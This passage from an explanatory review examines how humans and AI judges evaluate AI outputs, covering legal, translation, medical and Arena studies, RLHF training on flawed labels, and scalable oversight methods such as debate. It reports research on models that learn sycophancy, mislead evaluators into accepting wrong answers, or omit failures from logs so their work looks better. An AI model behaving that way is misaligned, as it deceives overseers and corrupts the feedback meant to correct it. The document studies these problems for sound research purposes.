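The researchers took 30 tasks from a collection that Harvey uses to test legal AI, such as analysing a court order or drafting a checklist for a share purchase. For each task, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" outputs. The instructions differed only in the levels they set for six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, and the researchers deliberately kept these levels close. When GPT-5.4 compared outputs, it preferred excellent to good in 69 of 100 pairs and good to intermediate in 67.

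The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three against a rubric written by legal experts or compared the three possible pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task and produced 1,539 scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Measure | Comparing | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
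| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For the rubrics, a "single judgment" means checking whether one lawyer gave the better of two outputs the higher score, with a tie counting as half.

The speed of the comparisons is a reason for caution as well as an advantage. Based on the differences in length that *JudgmentBench* reports, the three outputs for a typical task ran to roughly 4,500 words in total, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 300 words a minute. Scoring three outputs took about 14 minutes, but comparing all three pairs took only about six. The lawyers making comparisons probably skimmed, as the Norwegian law examiners did.

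### Why the two pairs of figures differ in size

Comparing beats scoring by about 13 percentage points on one measure and by 0.758 in rank correlation, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second gap is much larger mostly because it reflects pooled judgments. The percentages describe one lawyer judging one pair, whereas the rank correlations describe the combined verdict of all the lawyers who did a task by the same method, about 17 judgments per pair of quality levels.

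The majority of 17 independent judgments is right about 93% of the time if each judgment is right 66.9% of the time, but only about 64% of the time if each is right 54.2% of the time. The actual results were close to these figures, with 91% of the pairs of levels in the intended order under the pooled comparisons and 57% under the average rubric scores.

The correlation also magnifies small differences because there are only three levels to rank. Without ties, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1 for any one task, so swapping two neighbouring levels in a correct ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.5. Guessing would give an average correlation of 0 but score 50% on the other measure. Single comparisons beat chance by 16.9 points and single rubric judgments by 4.2.

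The relevant measure depends on how a developer uses the judgments. The 0.908 figure applies to ranking a few AI models with many judgments each. A developer who collects one preference label per pair gets labels that are right about two thirds of the time. Pooling judgments helps only if the typical judge, or the rubric, tends to favor the better output.

### What happened when the weaker output was longer

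In the original pairs, the higher-level output was longer 99.3% of the time. A judge who always chose the longer output would have been right far more often than the lawyers, so the lawyers clearly weren't following that rule. But it is impossible to tell from the original data how much length helped them.

The researchers then reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent output and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one, longer than the excellent output by as much as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent output had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 2,000. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs, each matched to a pair they had judged before. They chose the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% for the earlier pairs.

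To estimate the part that length played, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

Solving the two equations gives 13.3 points for L, the contribution of length, and 7.0 for Q, the contribution of everything else. Length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage of 20.3 points above chance, although the margin of error runs from about 44% to 94%.

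This model implies that the excellent output would have won 57.0% of the time if the two outputs had been equally long, which is not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. But the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and length may have helped the rubric scores too. Nobody scored the rebuilt pairs with rubrics, so *JudgmentBench* does not show how much better than rubrics comparison would do if length no longer indicated which output was excellent.

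One reading of the test is that the lawyers were biased toward longer outputs. Someone who skims two long memos may assume the longer one is more thorough without checking what the extra pages contain. The size of the gap in length made little difference, which offers some support for this reading. In the original pairs, the lawyers chose the better output 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. If longer outputs had won because they contained more useful analysis, a gap of 1,500 words should have mattered more than a gap of 200.

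Alternatively, length may have been part of the quality. Good legal work often covers exceptions and competing interpretations, which takes space, and the instructions for an excellent output asked for completeness. A model told to write 2,000 words instead of 1,000 may also add analysis that a client would want. If so, some of the rebuilt "weaker" outputs may have been better, and the lawyers would have been right to change their minds.

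The short reading times and the flat pattern across gaps make bias a somewhat more likely explanation than real improvement for at least part of the effect. To tell them apart, researchers would need to lengthen outputs with padding alone, or have experts take their time checking whether the longer versions had improved.

The test also shows how much the high correlation depends on which pairs are compared. If 17 independent judgments are each right 43.7% of the time, their majority is right about 30% of the time. The pooling that produced the 0.908 correlation would therefore make the ranking worse on pairs like these, assuming the intended order is still correct.

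### Senior lawyers and doubtful rubrics

The lawyers with the most experience agreed least with the intended order:

| Years of experience | Right when comparing | Right when scoring | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 74.6% | 64.9% | 9.7 |
| 4–7 | 74.3% | 55.5% | 18.7 |
| 8–11 | 67.5% | 55.5% | 12.0 |
| 12–15 | 68.6% | 51.4% | 17.2 |
| 16–19 | 63.7% | 55.0% | 8.6 |
| 20 or more | 55.7% | 50.6% | 5.0 |

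Some of these groups are small. Only seven lawyers had 20 or more years of experience, and only three had three or fewer. Still, the decline in the comparison column raises doubts about the headline result, because one would expect the most experienced lawyers to be the best judges of legal work. Perhaps they gave less weight to length, or perhaps they cared about qualities that the instructions to Claude did not vary, in which case the intended order is a poor answer key. *JudgmentBench* does not break down the length test by seniority, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

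The rubrics may also have been poor measures of quality. Some had more than 20 criteria, but one had only two. On individual criteria, two outputs from different quality levels received the same points about three quarters of the time. When the points differed, the better output was only slightly more likely to score higher. For example, excellent outputs received more points than good ones in 13.3% of comparisons and fewer in 11.1%. The lawyers applied the rubrics with moderate consistency (0.442, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the scores reflected something about the outputs, but it had little to do with the differences that the researchers had created.

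*JudgmentBench* is therefore good evidence that comparing outputs worked better than scoring them with these rubrics, but much weaker evidence against grading in general. Grading worked well when Walland and Benton's examiners used a simplified mark scheme.

All eight AI judges that the researchers tested also matched the intended order more often when comparing than when scoring. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 89.0% of the time when comparing and 46.5% when scoring. A model that strongly favoured length would get a similar result on these pairs, so Claude's large apparent lead over the lawyers may not reflect better judgement.

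### How often professionals agree

Researchers often have no intended ranking of the outputs to check against, so they can only check whether experts agree. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had people from 44 occupations compare AI models' output with a human professional's for *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on realistic professional work. The graders saw the request, any reference files and the unlabelled pieces of work, which could be spreadsheets, slides or legal documents. They spent over an hour on each comparison, on average.

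Two experts who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. These rates count matching choices as full agreement and a tie declared by only one judge as half agreement.

These agreement rates are less impressive than they look. Two judges who choose at random agree half the time if they never declare a tie. If each judge independently prefers the human's work on 80% of tasks, they agree 68% of the time even if neither can tell which tasks the AI did well. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to distinguish from the professionals' and less likely to win. Agreement may therefore fall as models improve.

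When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they judged GPT-5's work to be better in 23% of their ratings. Neither the original experts nor the reviewers had an answer key.

Presentation mattered even to experts who took an hour. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall in these 2025 tests and was particularly strong on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy. Telling GPT-5 to check its files carefully, mostly for visual faults, raised its win rate by five percentage points. Much of this preference for good presentation is legitimate, because a client who orders a slide deck wants readable slides. But it means a win rate doesn't show whether a model's calculations were right.

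### Near-experts and deep experts

In *GDPval*, each expert came from the relevant occupation. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* whether matching experts by occupation is specific enough. They studied long AI-written reports that cite the literature to answer research questions, mostly in computer science. Five experts, four of them with PhDs, read and ranked three reports at a time, which took 45 to 50 minutes.

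Two experts made the same choice on 55.0% of pairs. If only one of them called a tie, that counted as a disagreement, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 71% in *GDPval*. Hwang and colleagues also report 82.9% agreement with half credit for such ties. That cannot be right if the rest of the calculation is the same, because half credit for every disagreement would raise 55.0% to only 77.5%.

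Agreement depended heavily on which systems had written the reports. It was 73.1% when the reports came from two systems of very different quality and 55.3% when they came from the two best. The judges and the task were the same, so this is more direct evidence than the essay studies gave that close pairs are harder to judge.

The researchers then varied how well the experts knew the topic. In the "near-expert" condition, four experts picked existing questions within or close to their field. In the "deep-expert" condition, all five wrote new questions about subjects they knew intimately, usually from their own research. In both conditions, the experts ranked the reports and judged them on individual aspects, such as whether each passage was relevant. The researchers compared these judgments with an AI judge's scores.

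| | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged | 60 | 75 |
| AI judge agreed with overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| AI judge agreed on relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| AI judge agreed on whether citations supported the claims | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that AI judges can substitute for a general researcher but cannot yet reproduce the judgments of someone who knows the subject deeply. If so, a developer who checks an AI judge against near-experts will overestimate how well it matches experts.

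There are too few pairs to establish this firmly, and the gap in overall preference, which is less than eight points, could easily be chance. The two conditions also used different questions, and one of the AI systems changed between them. On relevance, the difference ran the other way, with the deep experts agreeing more with the AI judge.

In a follow-up, the researchers showed experts 151 cases in which the AI judge had disagreed with them about the relevance of a passage, along with the AI's reasoning where it was available. The experts could keep their own answer, switch to the AI's or call the difference subjective. Near-experts and deep experts kept their own answer about equally often, in 15% to 17% of cases, but near-experts were more likely to switch and deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective. Near-experts may have been learning from the AI's explanation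 or giving in to it, and the researchers couldn't tell which without an answer key.

Experts also disagreed because they wanted different things. One expert's preferences mostly followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to citations. Such differences matter less when researchers average over many reports. The AI judge's scores correlated with the experts' preferences at 0.40 for whole systems but only 0.25 for individual reports. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend using overall preferences to rank systems, and separate judgments of each aspect to find out what is wrong with a report.

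### What happened in machine translation

Researchers who evaluate machine translation met these problems earlier because their systems became fluent earlier. From 2008 to 2016, the field's main annual competition, WMT, ranked systems by having people compare translations. It then switched to having people, often crowd workers, score translations from 0 to 100. By 2020, the best systems were good enough that the choice of judges changed the results.

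Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators re-evaluate translations from a translation competition. The professionals marked every error and labelled it as major or minor. The scoring usually deducted five points for a major error and one for a minor error. For Chinese-to-English translations, the resulting ranking correlated negatively with the competition's ranking by crowd workers. The crowd workers had ranked one human translation last of nine, while the professionals ranked it second of ten, behind another human translation.

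That contrast mixes expertise with method, since crowd workers gave scores and professionals marked errors. The competition's crowd workers also had only a reference translation to check against, not the Chinese original. But Freitag and colleagues also had a crowd and a separate group of professionals score the same translations on the same scale, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect. These are some of the results for English to German:

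| Translation | Crowd's average score | Professionals' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Second human translation | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Human paraphrase of a translation | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Weakest machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The crowd saw some of the difference, since it ranked both ordinary human translations highest. But its scores for all ten translations fell within half a point of each other, while the professionals' scores covered almost two points. In the impression model's terms, the crowd had a low sensitivity to quality.

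The scores for the paraphrase also suggest that crowd workers share a preference. Linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as they could without changing its meaning. Crowd workers scored the result below the best machine translation, while professionals scored it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues infer that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easy to check word by word.

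Freitag and colleagues argue that simple ratings from inexperienced crowd workers can provide a useful signal when machine translations are poor, but that noise or bias may obscure it as quality improves. The impression model predicts the same. Some automatic measures of translation quality matched the professionals' ranking better than the competition's human scores did.

These crowd workers gave scores, so the study doesn't show how they would have done by comparing.

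### Putting translations side by side

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) returned to pairwise comparison, this time with professional translators. They chose pairs of systems that were close in quality and had 18 translators evaluate the output in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two. The same three people judged each translation by all three methods.

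| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

On this scale of agreement, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was barely higher when evaluators only chose between translations than when they marked errors in one translation at a time. Combining the two methods gave the clearest gain, at least for German.

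Seeing both translations together also helped translators mark errors consistently. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it in the same place in both 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time when they saw them side by side. For English to German, the rate rose from 45% to 79%. Marking an error in one translation but missing it in the other creates a false difference between them, which may explain why separate marking produced the fewest ties.

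Translators also found more serious errors of meaning in the Chinese-to-English translations when they marked them side by side. Song and colleagues reviewed a sample and found that the translators had overlooked many of these errors when marking one text at a time. If one translation has a date or a negation that the other lacks, the contrast draws attention to it. The impression model leaves out this advantage of comparison because it treats evaluators as equally sensitive to quality in both methods.

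However, the study's translators marked single translations in 2023 and compared translations side by side in 2024, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

All three methods picked the same winner in nine of the ten pairs of systems. In the remaining pair, the difference was small enough to be chance when translators only chose the better translation. Choosing cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, so it is a sensible way to rank systems when the judges are professionals. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations side by side might help crowd workers agree more, but they didn't test this. Someone who reads no Chinese could notice that two English translations give different dates, but wouldn't know which date was right.

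### Public votes and expert votes

The largest collection of comparisons between AI outputs comes from the public. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, anyone can type a prompt and see answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the visitor then votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards. The "both are bad" option records a little about absolute quality, which a forced choice between the two answers would not.

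*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) warns that such votes reward answers that seem helpful but do little to enforce factual correctness. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing as few as 0.003% of the votes could change the order at the top of the rankings. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) reports that a much smaller set of 3,355 comparisons by 58 expert-level annotators, mostly graduate students, was considerably more robust. This makes the expert comparisons more reliable but doesn't show whether the annotators chose the better answers.

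Arena also publishes an expert ranking, which can differ sharply from the general one. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the two using data from December 2025, after adjusting for style. In the general ranking, Claude Opus 4.5 had 1,460 points and Grok 4.1 had 1,465, so each would be expected to win about half of their contests. In the expert ranking, Claude had 1,545 points and Grok had 1,440. On the usual scale for such ratings, Claude would be expected to win about 65% of the time with that 105-point lead.

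The expert and general rankings differ in their questions as well as their voters, so the gap between them may not mean that experts saw a difference that the public missed. LMArena built the expert ranking from the hardest prompts that expert users had written, and Arena likewise defines it by who created the prompts. Claude may have been better at hard questions and no better at easy ones, in which case both groups could be right. Consistent with this, the typical model that reasons at length before answering gained 15 points in the expert ranking, while the typical model that answers without such reasoning lost 9. To isolate the effect of expertise, Arena would need to show the same pairs of answers to experts and to the general public, as Freitag and colleagues did with translations.

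Medicine has a separate leaderboard with checks on who votes. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians, who asked their own medical questions and compared answers from two of 12 models. The site verified the professional licences of most of the clinicians. Only about a third of the questions were about the kind of medical knowledge that exams test. Many others were about treatment choices or communication with patients, where there may be no single right answer.

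Clinicians explained 153 of their choices. About a third of the explanations mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. Two correct answers can still differ in detail, so the lower share for accuracy doesn't mean that the clinicians cared little about it. Some who mentioned accuracy had caught errors that a lay reader would probably miss, such as a description of a feature that was not in a microscope image.

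The clinicians also tended to prefer longer answers. The median length was 4,386 characters for the answers they chose and 3,804 for those they rejected. Wu and colleagues argue that length itself had little effect, because it no longer predicted the choices after they controlled for which model wrote each answer and how it was formatted, whereas bold text and lists still predicted them. Their estimate for length was very uncertain, though, and if a model habitually writes long answers, it is hard to tell whether it wins because of its content or length. Lengthening the weaker answers, as the *JudgmentBench* researchers did, would be a stronger test.

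## Training on labels from people who cannot check the answer

In most of the experiments so far, the judges' decisions did not change the work they were judging, so a mistake that judges shared only put some answers in the wrong order. When a developer trains a chatbot on people's choices, a shared mistake also leads the chatbot to write more of the answers that people wrongly prefer.

### How training amplifies a shared mistake

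Suppose a user's question contains a false belief. A chatbot endorses the belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the other 80%. Annotators who cannot check the facts compare one answer of each kind, and in 55% of comparisons they pick the one that endorses the belief. Their labels then affect the chatbot in two steps.

1. The reward model learns that endorsing answers are slightly better. In the Bradley–Terry model, winning 55% of comparisons corresponds to a lead of 0.2 points. The annotators often disagreed, but the reward model applies this lead every time.
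2. If two new answers are otherwise equally good, the one that endorses the belief scores higher, so training makes the chatbot endorse the false belief more often.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this process mathematically. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training against a reward model built from people's judgments. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief. In the ideal case they study, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards instead of keeping the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. If every endorsing answer has the same lead over every correction, then

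new odds of endorsing = old odds × e^(β × lead)

If endorsing answers start with a 20% share, their odds are 0.25. With a lead of 0.2 points, their share rises to 23% when β is 1, 65% when β is 10 and 93% when β is 20. If the annotators had instead picked the correction 55% of the time, a β of 20 would have cut the share to less than 1%. Under strong training, which answer the annotators prefer can matter more than how often they pick it.

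In practice, the lead varies from pair to pair, and a few clear verdicts can outweigh many weak ones. For example, annotators might pick the endorsing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs, but the correction 99% of the time in a tenth. The endorsing answer's average lead is then (9 × 0.2 − 4.6) / 10, or about −0.28, so light training makes the chatbot endorse the belief less often. The result of stronger training depends more on the highest-scoring answers, so a few endorsing answers with very high scores could reverse the effect.

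Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favor answers that endorse a user's false belief. For each of many factual questions, they had a model write 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it. The reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they chose from more answers, the chosen answer endorsed the false belief more often on the questions where endorsing answers had scored higher, and less often on the others.

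Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for answers that endorse a false belief, by just enough to stop training from making such answers more common. They acknowledge that detecting endorsement reliably is difficult. The developer would also have to know which beliefs are false, and cannot learn this from the labels if the annotators don't know.

### Agreeable answers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether the labels themselves favored agreement with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data and had GPT-4 describe how each pair differed on 23 features. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness also made a response more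 likely to be preferred.

They then ran a test unusually close to comparison by evaluators who cannot check the work. Crowd workers who could not use the internet compared two responses to a user's misconception, one that corrected it helpfully and one that endorsed it convincingly. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

On the hardest misconceptions, a reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false response higher than the true one 45% of the time. When the true response was a correction with no explanation, the false response scored higher for 95% of the full set of misconceptions. The researchers had selected the false responses for persuasiveness from thousands of attempts, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary answers.

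Using this reward model had mixed effects. In one test, users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. The chatbot repeated the mistake less often when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, but more often as Claude 2's reinforcement learning went on. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference labels cannot be the only cause.

A later paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), re-examined three collections of preference labels, including the Anthropic data. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This weakens the claim that human labels generally teach flattery. It doesn't conflict with what Shapira and colleagues found, because they tested only questions with a false belief.

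Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because that person may share the misconception in it. They have not tested this. If they are right, Meta's procedure, in which annotators wrote their own prompts, has this drawback, and so does collecting labels from ordinary users.

### Assertive answers

Confident wording can also hide mistakes from evaluators. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told AI models to answer some prompts cautiously and others assertively. Crowd workers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowd workers missed more factual errors when the answers were assertive. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowd workers reported more.

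Other crowd workers rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, though this doesn't show which influenced the other. In a related experiment, refusing to answer lowered the quality rating more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less. This resembles the exam study in which examiners seemed to favour wrong answers over blanks.

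These workers saw answers two at a time but judged each one on its own. Asking them to choose between the answers might not have helped. When Tripathi and colleagues rewrote losing answers to be more assertive or otherwise more appealing, AI judges changed their verdicts more often when comparing answers than when scoring them individually.

Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning, was more assertive than another company's model at the same rated quality. The models differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning made Llama 2 more assertive.

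### Evaluators before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judged the outputs of two small, now old models before and after RLHF. The evaluators judged whether each output was correct rather than comparing pairs.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes and could consult the passage. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to test each one.

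For the questions, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and the other on preference votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks evaluators tended to run.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
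|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs' real accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. They spent about as long on the outputs as before, so reduced effort does not explain the change. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose much less.

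Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that flaws in the experiment caused much of this result. The training software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could not have identified a correct answer. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

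The critics reran the version based on Arena votes with the full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Wen's team replied in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They stood by their claim, saying that cutting long texts is common and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long document.

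The critique is a good reason not to treat the question-answering result as typical of RLHF. It doesn't refute the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after this training, because the critics did not repeat the human evaluation. They also did not rerun the programming experiment, where the software had cut about a third of the problem descriptions.

The rerun also suggests that preference-based rewards work better when the relevant text is available, since much the same kind of reward raised accuracy with the text and hardly did so without it. The critics restored the text to both the model and the reward model at once, so their results don't show which needed it more.

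### Evaluators who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses evaluators who reason sensibly but don't see everything that happened. They compare records of an AI agent's work, such as software logs, and estimate how likely different possibilities are for whatever the records leave out. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more labels would not solve the problem.

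In one of their examples, an agent has installed one program and can try to install a second, which works half the time. The log always shows a success, but the agent can choose whether it also shows failures. With one set of values from the paper, the outcomes are worth:

| Outcome of the second installation | True value | Value the evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 11 | 11 |
| Fails, and the log shows it | −4 | −4 |
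| Fails, and the log does not show it | −5 | −2 |

If the log doesn't mention the second program, the evaluator can't tell whether the installation failed, which is worth −5, or the agent stopped after the first program, which is worth 1. The evaluator considers these equally likely and assigns their average, −2.

Showing failures is worth (11 − 4) / 2, or 3.5 points on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. Leaving them out is worth (11 − 5) / 2, or 3 points, but the evaluator values it at (11 − 2) / 2, or 4.5. Training on this evaluator's comparisons therefore favours the worse behaviour.

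An evaluator would avoid this mistake if they thought a silent log had more than a five in six chance of meaning an unseen failure, because showing failures would then look better. But suspicion can also do harm. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the first program and collect 1 point. An evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log means a failure would value stopping at −4.4, so training would favour attempting the installation and showing any failure, which is actually worth −2.5.

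Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases where the same events always produce the same record. If training on such comparisons leads to worse behaviour than training on the evaluators' true preferences would, the agent's work more often looks better than it is, or the agent gives up real performance so that evaluators don't underrate it, or both. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model.

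A developer who knew what evaluators believed about the parts they could not see could try to correct for those beliefs. In four small simulations, this correction produced the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attributed one of those results to luck. But two different sets of preferences can sometimes produce exactly the same choices, and then a developer cannot tell them apart however many comparisons they collect. Someone reading a proof they cannot follow has a similar problem, because they see every line but have to guess whether the steps are valid.

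### When imperfect labels still help

Evaluators' errors do less harm when they don't depend on anything the model can change, such as its tone. Imagine an evaluator who accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, however the answers are written. Then

approval rate = 20% + 0.7 × accuracy

A chatbot that is right 40% of the time wins approval 48% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time wins approval 76% of the time. Because a chatbot can win more approval only by being right more often, the evaluators' errors slow training but do not push it in the wrong direction.

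*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies this idea to agents that operate a computer. An AI evaluator judges from a screenshot whether the agent has completed its task. The researchers measured how often this evaluator made each kind of error on each operating system, then used these rates to correct the reward.

The correction stops working if training changes the error rates. Suppose 40% of a model's programs are right, and an evaluator accepts 30% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of right ones. The evaluator then approves 54% of the programs. If training raises the acceptance rate for wrong programs to 48%, about the level that Wen and colleagues found, but leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, the evaluator approves 65%. A developer who still used the old error rates would conclude that accuracy had risen from 40% to 58%.

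To avoid this, the developer has to keep measuring the error rates on new outputs whose correctness is known. Published work often lacks even simpler checks. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which did not report how often their annotators agreed.

A model can also do better than its labels if it is already more capable than the labeller. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes than the labelling model. It came close to GPT-3.5's performance when the training also reinforced its confident answers even when they disagreed with the labels. The labels mainly served to specify the task. The approach worked much less well for predicting which chatbot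 answers people would prefer, which is what a reward model does.

The judge may not need to be more capable than the model being trained. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that training on AI feedback has worked even when the judge and the chatbot started as the same model. However, the original experiments measured success mainly by people's preferences, so they provide less evidence about whether the answers became more accurate.

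Another approach is to combine many cheap AI labels with a small number of good human ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a method for doing this that can provably recover human preferences even if the AI labels are biased. When people cannot check the answers, the method would also recover their mistakes.

Some developers limit preference training to tasks that their reward model can judge. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, uses preference training to make final responses concise, helpful and harmless. The developers left out one set of prompts partly because its complex instructions were hard for the reward model to evaluate consistently. They also subtracted points for length, which counteracts a known bias towards longer answers but could penalise answers that need to be long.

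### Scoring answers against a rubric

Developers can also replace an overall preference with a rubric. For a medical question, the rubric might give three points for recommending urgent care and two for asking about current medication, and deduct four for suggesting a dangerous dose. An AI judge checks each item, and the total becomes the reward. A longer or more confident answer scores higher only if it meets more of the criteria.

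Gunjal and colleagues tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), using medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, a model trained with rubrics did better than one trained on an AI judge's overall ratings. This is encouraging, but HealthBench also grades answers with doctor-written rubrics, so it may favour a model trained with rubrics.

Rubrics reduce what the judge needs to know because an expert has already decided what a good answer should contain. They help most when a less knowledgeable judge can check each item, such as whether an answer recommends urgent care. They can still miss important differences in quality, as the legal rubrics in *JudgmentBench* did.

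In experiments by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers looked for specific types of error, much as they would with a rubric. They could not easily check for factual errors, and they missed more of them when answers were assertive. In another test, the researchers showed workers responses written for a different prompt. The workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, even though the mismatch could not have caused either.

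An expert writing a rubric for a new proof or research plan may not know in advance what a good answer should contain. The rubric could include an item such as "every step is valid", but a judge who cannot follow the proof would have to guess whether to award the points.

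## Giving evaluators help: experiments in scalable oversight

Someone who cannot check a whole proof may still be able to check one step that somebody else has singled out. Scalable oversight is a family of methods that use this to help evaluators supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The methods aim to turn a task the evaluator cannot grade into smaller judgments the evaluator can make.

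Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge decides which side is right. Suppose one system defends a 400-step proof, and the other objects that step 212 applies a theorem about finite sets to an infinite one. The judge can settle the dispute by checking whether that set is infinite, without following the other 399 steps. Proponents hope that a false answer always depends on a false claim that an opponent can find and point out.

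*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes two other approaches. In critique, an AI model lists possible flaws in an answer, and the judge reads the list before deciding whether the answer is correct. In a prover–verifier game, a strong model has to write solutions that a weaker one can check. A fourth approach divides a question among specialists, each of whom judges only the part in their own field.

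| Method | What the judge gets | Judge's final step |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Arguments for two opposing answers | Comparison of the two sides |
| Critique | A list of possible flaws in one answer | Verdict on the answer |
| Prover–verifier game | A solution that is meant to be easy to check | Verdict on the solution |
| Divided expertise | One option from the judge's own field | Verdict on that option |

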